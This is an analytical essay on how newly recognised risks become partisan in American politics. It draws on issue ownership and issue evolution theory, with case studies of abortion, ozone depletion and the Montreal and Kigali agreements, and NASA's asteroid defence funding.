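A party can own a valence issue without the other party opposing the goal. In all 27 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1973 to 2010, a majority of Americans said the country spent too little on improving and protecting health. Democrats usually led by double digits as the party better able to handle the issue, but Republicans also wanted people to live longer and pay less for health care. In 2003 a Republican Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to cover prescription drugs. An issue can also divide the parties without either owning it in Egan's sense. He excludes abortion and guns because Americans disagree about the goal, so no position improves a party's reputation with everyone.

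These scholars' findings suggest a path from ownership to opposition, though none of them sets it out in full. It begins when one party emphasises a risk. Its activists care about the subject, its officeholders introduce bills, and voters start to associate the risk with the party. The other party has no advantage on the risk and talks about something else. Its supporters then hear about the danger mainly from politicians they dislike, and Nicholson's experiments on out-party cues suggest that this alone could turn some of them against proposals to address it.

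One party can own an issue without its rivals having to oppose anything. That changes when the owner proposes a remedy with a visible cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of voters want a danger reduced and 45% dislike the tax that would pay for it. A rival that opposed reducing the danger could appeal to at most 10% of voters, but one that opposed the tax could appeal to 45%. Businesses that would pay the tax also have a reason to support that rival. Once the rival opposes the tax, its politicians have a motive to question how serious the danger is, since a small danger doesn't justify a large cost. The parties can then come to disagree about the facts as well as the remedy.

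The rival could instead try to match the owner, but it may get little credit. Bill Clinton's efforts to cut taxes for families with children and the working poor barely reduced the Republican lead on taxes, and Democrats kept their lead on health care after Republicans passed the 2003 Medicare drug benefit. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresh found in *The limits of issue ownership dynamics* that a party's supporters are the most willing to update their beliefs about it, while its opponents are unaffected. A party that takes up its rival's issue would therefore mostly persuade people who already vote for it.

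If the remedy is cheap, the rival party has little to oppose, and the issue can remain one party's specialty for decades without becoming a dispute between the parties.

### How parties change sides

Ownership research explains why parties stress different issues better than it explains how they come to take opposite positions. Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed the theory of issue evolution to explain how positions diverge, first in articles and then in a 1989 book. They thought that most issues interest only specialists, but that politicians occasionally divide over one along party lines. Voters' opinions and party loyalties then align only if voters notice the difference and care enough about it to change how they feel about the parties. Some of that change is quick, but most of it takes decades, as new voters replace old ones.

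Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, tested this order on racial desegregation. They scored the parties on congressional votes from 1945 to 1980. Republicans, the party of Abraham Lincoln, were more liberal on the issue at first. Democrats in Congress began to move left on it after the 1958 elections, and by the end of the period they were the more liberal party.

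The public noticed the parties' differences on race later. When a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, about 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart just before the 1964 election. Until then, racial liberals and conservatives had liked the two parties about equally, but from 1964 their feelings diverged.

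As Adams (1997) summarises it in *Abortion*, the theory requires an issue to cut across existing party lines, stay prominent for an unusually long time, and be "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion on it without special knowledge.

In issue evolution, politicians move first, but the theory doesn't explain why. In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), David Karol treats parties as coalitions of organised groups, and politicians as the managers of those coalitions. The groups, called policy demanders, have intense preferences on particular subjects and press the party to take positions on them. Karol argues that how a party changes its position depends on what has happened to these groups.

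Parties sometimes change position because a group already in their coalition wants something new. In *Coalition Maintenance*, his chapter on trade, Karol argues that economic or social change altered what the parties' allies wanted, and politicians cared more about their allies than about their old policies. Parties also change position to attract new groups, which is how Karol explains abortion and gun control in *Coalition Group Incorporation*. If a group leaves, politicians lose a reason to keep the position it wanted.

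In *Coalition Expansion*, Karol argues that party leaders have the most freedom to choose a position and persuade their supporters to accept it when there is no organised group to satisfy. His examples are defence spending and the balance between taxes and deficits. These positions may be unstable, and parties can reverse them quickly because they don't depend on groups slowly changing sides.

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) attributes even more power to groups. It argues that interest groups and activists are the key actors in parties, and that they agree on a common agenda and screen candidates for nomination by their loyalty to it. As a result, officeholders respond less to ordinary voters, and groups can take advantage when voters aren't paying attention. If this is right, most voters could want action on a risk and still have little influence on their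 party's position.

### Abortion from 1959 to 1994

Abortion was not a partisan issue when it entered American politics. In 1959 the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, published a model law allowing abortion in certain cases with two doctors' approval. California was the first state to take it up. In 1967 its Republican governor, Ronald Reagan, signed a law permitting abortion after rape or incest, or to protect a woman's physical or mental health. Karol and Thurston found in *From Personal to Partisan* that religion divided California's legislators more than party did in the 1960s, and that Catholics in both parties opposed reform. By the mid-1990s party had replaced religion as the main influence on their votes. Karol and Thurston attribute the change to growing ties between feminists and Democrats and between the Christian Right and Republicans. Polls showed that public opinion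 changed after the legislature did.

Adams examined 176 congressional votes on abortion from 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised it nationally, to 1994. Until 1979, Republican senators split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. By the end of the period, the share of Democratic votes in favour of legal abortion was 65 percentage points higher than the Republican share. Anti-abortion groups helped widen this gap by mobilising against pro-choice Republicans in Senate primaries between 1978 and 1990.

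Republican voters were on average more pro-choice than Democratic ones until the late 1980s, so politicians can't simply have been following their parties' voters. Voters moved later, in the direction Congress had taken. Among the quarter or so of Americans most opposed to abortion, Democrats led Republicans in party identification by 35 points in 1972 but trailed by 18 in 1992. Among the most pro-choice Americans, Democrats led by about 15 points in both years. Opinion on abortion had hardly changed, which suggests that many people changed party to match their views. Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, found that ideologically engaged voters, especially women, did this more often than they changed their views to match their party, which fits Achen and Bartels's earlier result.

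It is less clear how the parties in Congress changed their positions on abortion. Adams found that the vast majority of legislators voted on the same side over 90% of the time, so he credited the change to new members replacing old ones. Karol and Thurston found that many sitting legislators in California changed their positions. Adams's data may miss some changes of this kind, because national party conventions had already debated abortion by 1973 and some politicians may have changed their minds before their first recorded vote. The question matters for other issues because a party whose members adapt can change its position much faster than one that has to wait for new members.

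### A risk that no party owns

A newly recognised risk, such as that from advanced AI, may not belong to either party at first. Issue ownership theory predicts that neither party will then campaign on it much, since neither has a reputation on it to exploit. The party that starts passing laws and spending money on it should gradually become its owner. Voters may also link the risk to a party through the broader issue they group it with. The survey categories in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence* put climate change under the environment, where Democrats had the advantage, and nuclear weapons under defence, long a Republican strength. Voters could group an unfamiliar risk with either issue, depending on how politicians and the news describe it.

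Issue evolution theory predicts that most new risks will stay dormant, particularly technical ones, because few people can form a view on them without expert help. If politicians do divide over a risk and keep it on the agenda, voters should follow several years later. Until then, polls would show a small partisan gap even though the parties in Congress had already moved apart, so roll-call votes would show the split earlier than surveys.

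In Karol's account, whether an issue becomes partisan depends on organised groups. Until they get involved, party leaders can take almost any position and drop it again, and legislators may vote according to their own backgrounds and beliefs. Early agreement between the parties, or an early quarrel between two leaders, would therefore be a poor guide to the future. A lasting division becomes likely when groups on opposite sides of an issue settle in opposite parties and start to influence nominations. If the groups that care most about a risk work with both parties, or if nobody organises against them, neither party has much reason to make opposition to the cause part of its identity.

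## The cost of the remedy: ozone depletion

Efforts to protect the ozone layer faced organised opposition. Chemical companies fought regulation in the 1970s, several members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet tried to weaken the ozone treaty in 1987, and senior House Republicans tried to undo the resulting phase-out in 1995. None of them turned the issue into a lasting dispute between the parties. The usual explanation is that the remedy was cheap. The ozone case is useful for examining that idea because officials at the time recorded what they expected the remedy to cost and achieve.

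### From a 1974 paper to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, aerosol cans. They aren't flammable or toxic, and they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina of the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The chemicals would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they would break down and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Three years earlier, researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer, and one estimate was that a 1% loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

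Producers disputed the theory. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told a Senate panel that it was pure speculation. Consumers took it more seriously, and *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate substances that might harm the stratosphere, and in 1978 the agency banned CFC propellants in nonessential aerosols. CFC production for aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Sunstein thinks people responded so readily because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is little hardship.

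The ban didn't cover refrigeration or air conditioning. Most European governments, which had large CFC exporters to protect, did little. American policy also stalled after Reagan's election in 1980. In 1982 members of the US delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. But in 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would protect Americans at little or no extra cost.

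In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Accounts differ on how much this "ozone hole" influenced the treaty that followed. Sunstein thinks it captured the public's imagination and helped transform the negotiations. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, considers its effect on them negligible and gives more credit to American research institutions. Sunstein also stresses a 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. The hole probably made the danger more vivid to people who already took it seriously.

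The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze Europeans preferred. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The US Senate had already voted 80–2 to urge Reagan to seek strong controls, and in March 1988 it approved the treaty unanimously.

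Voters weren't pressing senators very hard. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988, between the signing and the Senate vote, in which ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it, and more worried about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Newspapers had also paid it little attention between 1977 and 1985. These findings are compatible with Sunstein's account of alarmed consumers, since their boycott came mostly before 1978. The poll ranking doesn't show how Democrats and Republicans differed, but with so little coverage, most voters would have received few messages about ozone from politicians.

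### A divided cabinet

Despite the unanimous vote, the Reagan administration had been seriously divided over the treaty. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has released declassified documents from the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet body that debated the American position. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opponents of a strong treaty, with support from the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House budget office and some White House staff. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA, under Lee Thomas, supported a strong treaty.

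Hodel's group questioned the science and warned of damage to the economy. Militello adds that Hodel wanted nearly universal participation, with every country bearing the same burden, and doubted that substitutes for CFCs would be safe or affordable. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, wrote in a memo of February 1987 that the administration might have to punish American industry or find itself allied with West Germany's Green Party. Opponents of climate treaties later raised many of the same objections about science, cost and countries that don't take part. So in 1987 powerful Republicans were already making arguments that could have turned ozone into a partisan issue.

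By spring the two sides were arguing mainly about a second round of cuts. Most agencies could accept a freeze followed by a 20% reduction, but the State Department and the EPA wanted a further 30% to follow almost automatically. In May the Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical of regulation, analysed both steps:

| Step | US deaths avoided | The Council's assessment |
|---|---|---|
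| Freeze and 20% cut | about 992,900 | benefits about 100 times the costs |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 more | also appeared economically justified |

The Council counted only deaths from skin cancer, leaving out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and damage to crops or fisheries, so it probably understated the benefits. On these figures the second step would save only about 7% of the lives, which made it the weaker part of the proposal. Militello explains that the State Department and the EPA had another reason for wanting it: companies could achieve a 20% cut with existing recycling and conservation methods, while a 50% cut would push them to develop substitutes.

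Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he didn't yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive considers the reasons for his decision something of a mystery. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Shultz's personal influence. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had also weakened conservatives in the administration. The economists' analysis, with its favourable ratio of benefits to costs, must have helped, but it doesn't fully explain the decision.

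The White House deliberately did not publicise that Reagan had overruled part of his cabinet. Republican voters saw their president praise a treaty that Democrats in Congress also wanted, so neither party's supporters received the conflicting signals from political leaders that open a partisan gap. This agreement was less secure than it looked, because if Hodel had won, a Republican president would have been resisting a treaty that most of the Senate favoured. But the 80–2 vote suggests that many Republican senators would have opposed him, and the dispute might have stayed within his party.

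### Why the chemical companies changed sides

In 1980 American makers and users of CFCs formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist regulation. In 1986 the Alliance supported an international agreement, and DuPont backed a worldwide freeze on emissions. This deprived Hodel's group of its natural allies, and Militello thinks business support for the treaty finally defeated the group.

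CFC production was concentrated in a few large firms, so if those firms changed their minds, the whole industry's position could change. Dialogue Earth puts DuPont's share of the world market at 25% in the late 1970s. By 1976 the company had identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement, and in 1980 it patented a process for making it. Around the time of the treaty, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. CFCs weren't especially profitable, and a worldwide phase-out would force customers to buy alternatives, which DuPont was well placed to sell.

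American companies also feared regulation that applied only to them. After the 1978 aerosol ban, Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs. The State Department warned the White House that, if the treaty talks failed, courts would probably compel the EPA to impose further cuts on American firms alone. A treaty was better for these firms because it would put their foreign competitors under similar limits, and its trade restrictions would discourage producers from moving to countries that hadn't joined.

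Kevin Fay, who spoke for the renamed alliance, gave a different account at a congressional hearing in 1995. He said that in 1980 its members had expected research to disprove the ozone theory, and that they changed their minds after taking part in the 1986 scientific review. That may well be true of some members. But the same companies had disputed the science when they had the most to lose from it, and by 1986 they had much stronger commercial reasons to accept it.

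Sources differ on whether substitutes made regulation possible or regulation produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth supports the first view, reporting that Congress dealt first with aerosols, which had readily available alternatives, and postponed uses that had none, so each technical advance made the next rule easier to pass. The argument for the second view is that a company has little reason to replace a cheap product that works well unless it expects to lose it. Benedick pointed out that the treaty set deadlines for chemicals that had no replacement yet, according to *Freon Easy*, a 1995 report in Phoenix New Times.

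Judging by the dates, the threat of regulation usually came before the substitutes. DuPont identified the substitute HFC-134a two years after Molina and Rowland's paper, when Congress had already held hearings, and its later patent applications clustered around the treaty. But the threat could work only because substitutes were chemically feasible. If DuPont's search in the 1970s had found nothing promising, the industry would probably have kept fighting regulation. Karen Litfin, who wrote a book on ozone policy, compared the problem to the chicken and the egg.

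Politically, it mattered most that companies expected to find affordable substitutes. The substitutes didn't need to be ready in 1987. The eventual cost was even lower than the EPA had forecast, but politicians who supported the treaty couldn't have known that.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on rich countries' emissions of greenhouse gases. Sunstein compared it with the Montreal Protocol to find out why the United States championed one treaty and rejected the other. He used estimates that were prominent when American officials made their decisions. The Montreal figures came from the EPA, and he compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

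| Estimated effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, if the US made its cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries taking part | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, if the US made its cuts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Each dollar spent under Montreal would have returned about $170 to Americans, and each dollar spent under Kyoto about 4 cents. The ozone cuts were worth making for the United States even if no other country joined. The cost of Kyoto depended on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion. Even the lowest was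 more than seven times the expected benefit. Kyoto's benefits were small because it put no limits on developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Most of the benefits of either treaty would arrive decades later, so their present value depends on how much analysts discount the future. The EPA used a fairly low discount rate for ozone, which made the distant benefits look larger. Sunstein's table also leaves out benefits to people in other countries, and it treats Kyoto as a single agreement, although its supporters hoped it would lead to broader ones. He claims that senators and officials had a rough sense of these numbers and that it shaped what they did, but he doesn't endorse the numbers himself.

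Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much deeper and more varied the response would need to be. The same difference came up after Shultz argued in 2015 that Reagan had treated the ozone treaty as an insurance policy and that Republicans should approach climate change the same way. Editors at the Wall Street Journal, where Gigot by then led the editorial page, replied that changing the refrigerant in home appliances was hardly comparable to giving up fossil fuels, and that DuPont had been able to offer replacements at a decent price (*Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories*, Physics Today, 2015). Lee Thomas, the former EPA head, wrote back that economically viable alternatives to fossil fuels existed too.

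Voters also react to what a remedy would cost them personally. Opponents of the ozone treaty had no figure comparable to the total cost of $2,700 per household that an industry-funded study estimated for Kyoto. That estimate received a great deal of publicity, though Sunstein considers it wildly inflated. Clinton administration officials estimated in one early analysis that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill.

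Sunstein's comparison explains the country's position on each treaty better than it explains partisanship. He stresses that the Senate was as united against Kyoto's terms as it had been in favour of Montreal, voting 95 to 0 in 1997. A costly remedy can therefore unite the parties in opposition. Cost gives a party something to campaign against, but it doesn't determine whether only one party will do so, or which one.

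### When people dislike the remedy

A costly remedy may also make people less willing to believe in the problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies, expecting people to become more sceptical of a danger when the proposed solution conflicted with their political values. Duke Today (2014), the news service of the researchers' university, reports that the experiments dealt with climate change, air pollution and crime.

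In the climate experiment, some participants read about a solution based on taxes or regulation, and others read about new technology promoted through the free market. The researchers then asked whether they accepted scientists' forecast of warming. According to IFLScience, a popular science site, 22% of Republicans accepted it after reading about regulation, and 55% did after reading about the free-market solution. Liberals could react similarly. In the crime study, supporters of gun control also showed scepticism, which Campbell and Kay attributed to their dislike of a proposed solution.

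If the effect is real, it helps explain how disagreement about solutions can become disagreement about facts. It would also give cheap remedies an extra advantage, because people who have nothing to fear from a solution have no motive to doubt the problem. But the experiments can't fully separate dislike of a solution from party cues. Many people associate environmental regulation with Democrats, so Republican participants may have been reacting to the people they imagined proposing it.

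The samples were also small, at 120 to 188 people per experiment. Even the largest experiment would have had only about 47 people in each group if participants were divided evenly between two parties and two versions of the text. With groups of that size, a 33-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points.

Larger experiments on climate messages have found much smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), whose many co-authors included Campbell and Kay, tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and the effects varied little by party. Separate replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, found only limited evidence that they worked. This research covered climate messages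 in general, so it isn't a direct test of solution aversion, but it does make a 33-point effect from one short text look too large. Solution aversion plausibly contributes to disputes about climate science, but the experimental evidence doesn't show that it is a major factor.

### The attempt to reopen the question in 1995

Ozone briefly became a partisan issue after the treaty took effect. In February 1992 NASA announced that scientists had found record levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over New England and eastern Canada, and warned of severe ozone losses if the Arctic became cold enough. The Senate voted 96–0 to move the end of CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. The Arctic did not get cold enough for the predicted hole to form, and critics accused NASA of inventing a scare to win funding.

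The deadline would also soon affect ordinary people, since owners of older air conditioners and refrigerators faced repairs or replacement. In January 1995 Tom DeLay of Texas, the third-ranking Republican in the House, introduced *H.R. 475*, a one-sentence bill to repeal the part of the Clean Air Act that protects the ozone layer. John Doolittle, a California Republican, also introduced a bill against the phase-out.

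*Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) describes a hearing on 20 September at which a House science subcommittee discussed both bills. The chairman, Republican Dana Rohrabacher, had called the theory of global warming "liberal clap trap" at worst. Fred Singer, who ran a group critical of environmental science, testified that scientists had reached no consensus on ozone depletion. Robert Watson, a White House science official, replied that hundreds of scientists from around the world, including former sceptics, had prepared and reviewed the assessments. Fay, speaking for an alliance of 250 companies, sided with Watson, as did Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, who said that policymakers had to use the best science available.

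Opponents of the phase-out did win a vote in Arizona. Phoenix New Times describes how the Republican-led legislature passed House Bill 2236, which allowed companies to make CFCs in the state despite the federal ban and the treaty. Its sponsor, Jean McGrath, kept a balloon of Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC, on her desk to argue that the gas was too heavy to reach the stratosphere, although scientists had already measured it there. Supporters argued that residents would have to pay for new cooling equipment or swelter without it. Governor Fife Symington dismissed fears about ozone as "hokey science" when he signed the bill. Nearly everyone agreed that it would have no practical effect, because federal law overrides state law. Some legislators, and the staff of a Texas legislator who copied the bill, valued it mainly as a protest against Washington.

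These politicians used arguments and tactics that later became common in the dispute over climate change. They also had a prominent Democrat to oppose in Vice President Al Gore, who had written about the dangers of ozone loss in a 1992 book. If cues from the opposing party divide voters, as the theory holds, this should have been enough to start a partisan split, at least among people who followed politics. Yet neither bill in Congress became law, and the phase-out went ahead.

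The main reason seems to be that the rebels had no powerful group behind them. The companies that might once have paid for such a campaign had invested in substitutes, and bringing back CFCs would have hurt them. In Karol's terms, ozone had no policy demander on the opposing side that could influence Republican nominations. Car owners and farmers were resentful, but they faced a one-time expense rather than a permanent threat to their livelihoods. The timing also helped, because by September 1995 the deadline was just over three months away and much of industry had already adapted. This evidence all concerns officeholders, so it doesn't rule out a temporary partisan gap among voters.

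### HFCs and the Kigali vote

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which include DuPont's HFC-134a, replaced CFCs in many products. They don't destroy ozone, but they trap far more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In 2016, countries meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs as well, which could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century. The amendment extended an ozone treaty to climate change, an issue that deeply divided Americans at the time.

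Before voting on the amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The law requires an 85% cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036, compared with average levels in 2011–2013. Its leading Senate sponsors were John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat.

Brookings' *Pivoting from global climate laggard to leader* (2022) gives reasons for the industry's support of the Kigali amendment that closely resemble those of the 1980s. American companies had developed alternatives to HFCs, countries outside the agreement would face trade restrictions, and states had begun to write their own rules, which could have left manufacturers with different standards across the country. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, usually sceptical of environmental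 regulation, urged senators to ratify the amendment quickly.

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27 (Congressional Record, 2022). All 48 Democrats and allied independents who were present voted yes, as did 21 Republicans, including their leader, Mitch McConnell. All 27 votes against came from Republicans. Support was therefore 100% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans, a gap of 56 points, whereas the original treaty had no gap. The amendment needed 64 votes, so it would have failed if six of the Republicans who supported it had voted no.

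Supporters had made it easier for Republicans to vote yes. Before the final vote, senators agreed 96–0 to add a declaration that China was not a developing country, which answered a complaint that the treaty favoured a rival. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, said she supported ratification because the AIM Act already required the same reductions, so the treaty would impose no new regulation at home. In the closing debate, Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, talked about exports, jobs and competition with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the result part of the strongest action any Congress had taken against climate change, but only after the vote.

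The Kigali vote helps separate the effects of cost and partisanship, because the remedy was cheap and industry supported it, but climate had already become a partisan subject. Almost no Republican would have voted for it if voters' and senators' loyalties on climate had been all that mattered, while a vote based only on cost should have looked like the one in 1988. The result lies between the two, which suggests that a cheap remedy can win back part of a party that has turned against a cause, but not all of it. Brookings contrasts the vote with the Inflation Reduction Act, a much larger climate law that had passed a few weeks earlier without a single Republican vote. The comparison is imperfect because that law also dealt with taxes and health care.

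Industry's agreement began to weaken once the EPA had to write the detailed rules. By September 2022 some companies were threatening to sue over its plans. Brookings listed unresolved disputes over how to divide the remaining allowances and whether the agency could ban single-use canisters, which make smuggling easier. Congress wrote the 85% cut into the AIM Act, so a later administration can loosen many of these rules but needs a new law to cancel the cut.

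## Low visibility and small budgets: asteroid defence

The ozone treaty imposed costs on chemical companies and car owners, but asteroid defence imposes almost none. Nobody has to change what they buy or how they run a business, and in 2019 the US programme cost each American less than 50 cents.

A politician would gain very little by opposing asteroid defence. It requires no tax large enough for voters to notice, and it threatens no industry that would reward its opponents. The organisations with a stake in it all support it, including laboratories in California and Maryland, a contractor in Utah, and observatories in Arizona and Hawaii. In Karol's terms, it has policy demanders on only one side. Experts also make most of the decisions, so politicians have few occasions to argue about them.

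Low cost and expert control can't fully explain why asteroid defence avoided partisan conflict. NASA's climate monitoring has both, yet it divided the parties far more than asteroid monitoring did in Pew's 2023 survey. One likely reason is that climate data can support expensive energy rules, while the discovery of a dangerous asteroid would lead only to another space mission.

### Lawmaking that few people notice

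Agreement between the parties is common in Congress, though it gets less news coverage than conflict. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee studied recorded votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress of that period, more than 71% of the House minority party voted for these bills on average, and in most Congresses the average was above 80%. For the most important laws, as listed by the political scientist David Mayhew, the average was 66%.

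Curry and Lee also listed 254 priorities that majority parties set between 1985 and 2016, and found that the majority achieved nothing on 49% of them. The University of Maryland's announcement of the research reported that majorities had only 10 clear successes without support from the minority party's members and top leaders. Curry and Lee developed the argument in their book *The Limits of Party*. The pattern has continued since their data ended. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that majorities of both parties voted for more than 80% of the laws enacted from 2012 to 2022.

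These figures include only bills that became law, so they leave out any that the minority party blocked. Blocking is fairly easy because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The figures are therefore better evidence that Congress needs both parties to pass a law than that the parties agree on most things.

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias claimed in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Slow Boring, 2021) that Congress acts across party lines "not despite a lack of public attention, but because of it". Their examples include a rewrite of federal schools policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, and the 2020 cut in HFCs. They argue that members of the party opposing the president don't want to help pass a famous bill, because its success makes the president look good and primary voters may punish them for supporting it. Supporting a bill that few voters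 have heard of carries little risk.

Lee's earlier article *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), on the Senate from 1981 to 2004, supports part of this reasoning. She argued that presidents tend to widen disagreement between the parties on the issues they champion, because their successes help their own party and may hurt the other. No president has made asteroid defence a central promise, so the opposing party has not had this reason to resist it.

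But Curry and Lee's results show that obscurity isn't necessary for agreement, because landmark laws also win substantial support from the minority party. They win less than laws in general do, as Bazelon and Yglesias would predict. Agreement could also cause obscurity, since reporters have less to write about when everyone agrees.

The "secret Congress" argument fits asteroid defence only if it is about obscure policies rather than obscure dangers. People know the danger from films, and it ranked first among the nine NASA priorities in Pew's survey. Congress has also put its main instructions on asteroids into much larger bills. It included the 2005 survey mandate in a NASA authorisation act, and a 2022 instruction to prioritise a new asteroid telescope in the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly concerned semiconductors and research. Members' votes on those laws are therefore weak evidence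 of their views on asteroids.

### Two survey targets, one of them without money

Congress took up the asteroid threat after a series of events made it easier to imagine. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, a slide deck from a space exploration advocacy group, lists an asteroid's close approach in 1989, the identification of the Chicxulub impact crater in 1990, and a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994. Congress ordered a study in 1990, and a House bill requested a survey in the mid-1990s.

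In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause global devastation. NASA met that target in 12 years, according to Popular Science.

The second target was much harder. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 directed NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. Party mattered little in the act's history. Its House sponsor was Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who had chaired the sceptical ozone hearing in 1995, and it was named after a California Democrat.

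Congress provided no money for the new asteroid search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, found that for the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it. That was about 0.02% of NASA's budget, and less than headquarters staff spent on travel.

### Where the money came from

Casey Dreier, the Planetary Society's chief of space policy, looked for a political explanation of why funding then rose so steeply, because the scientific case had been the same in 2005.

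| Fiscal year | White House request, $ million | Actual funding, $ million | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.02% |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.11% |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.23% |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 0.31% |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 0.37% |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 0.73% |

The first jump in NASA's asteroid search budget came after the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and began planning to send them to an asteroid instead. A 2010 report by the National Research Council had made the scientific case for a better search, but NASA's budget request also described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources" for exploration. The second jump came with the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA cited the need to find a suitable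 asteroid as a reason for doubling the search budget.

In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion does not appear to have prompted the 2014 increase, because Dreier says the White House had already settled its request by then.

The third jump paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid to change its path. Congress began funding DART in 2017, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier attributes this mainly to local interests. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the project, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to follow.

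Dreier's explanation is strongest for the first two increases, because NASA cited human spaceflight as a reason for them in its budget documents. For DART, he infers the motive from the timing and the laboratory's need for work. In later slides, the Planetary Society similarly concluded that outside events lead to new policies while events inside NASA lead to funding.

Agreement between the parties removed opposition to asteroid defence but gave no one a strong reason to pay for it. Funding came when the work also served a goal that officials or members of Congress already had. An issue that nobody opposes may also have few determined supporters, because politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster that voters don't expect soon.

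### DART and the missed deadline

DART, launched in November 2021, was the first test of a method for deflecting an asteroid. It struck the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and changed the asteroid's orbit around a larger one.

The search went less well. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that NASA had located about 24% of the 140-metre objects by 2014 and 45% by April 2025, half of what the law had required by 2020. It noted that NASA fell short despite public support, instructions from Congress and several expert studies. As of May 2025, the office in charge had one full-time civil servant.

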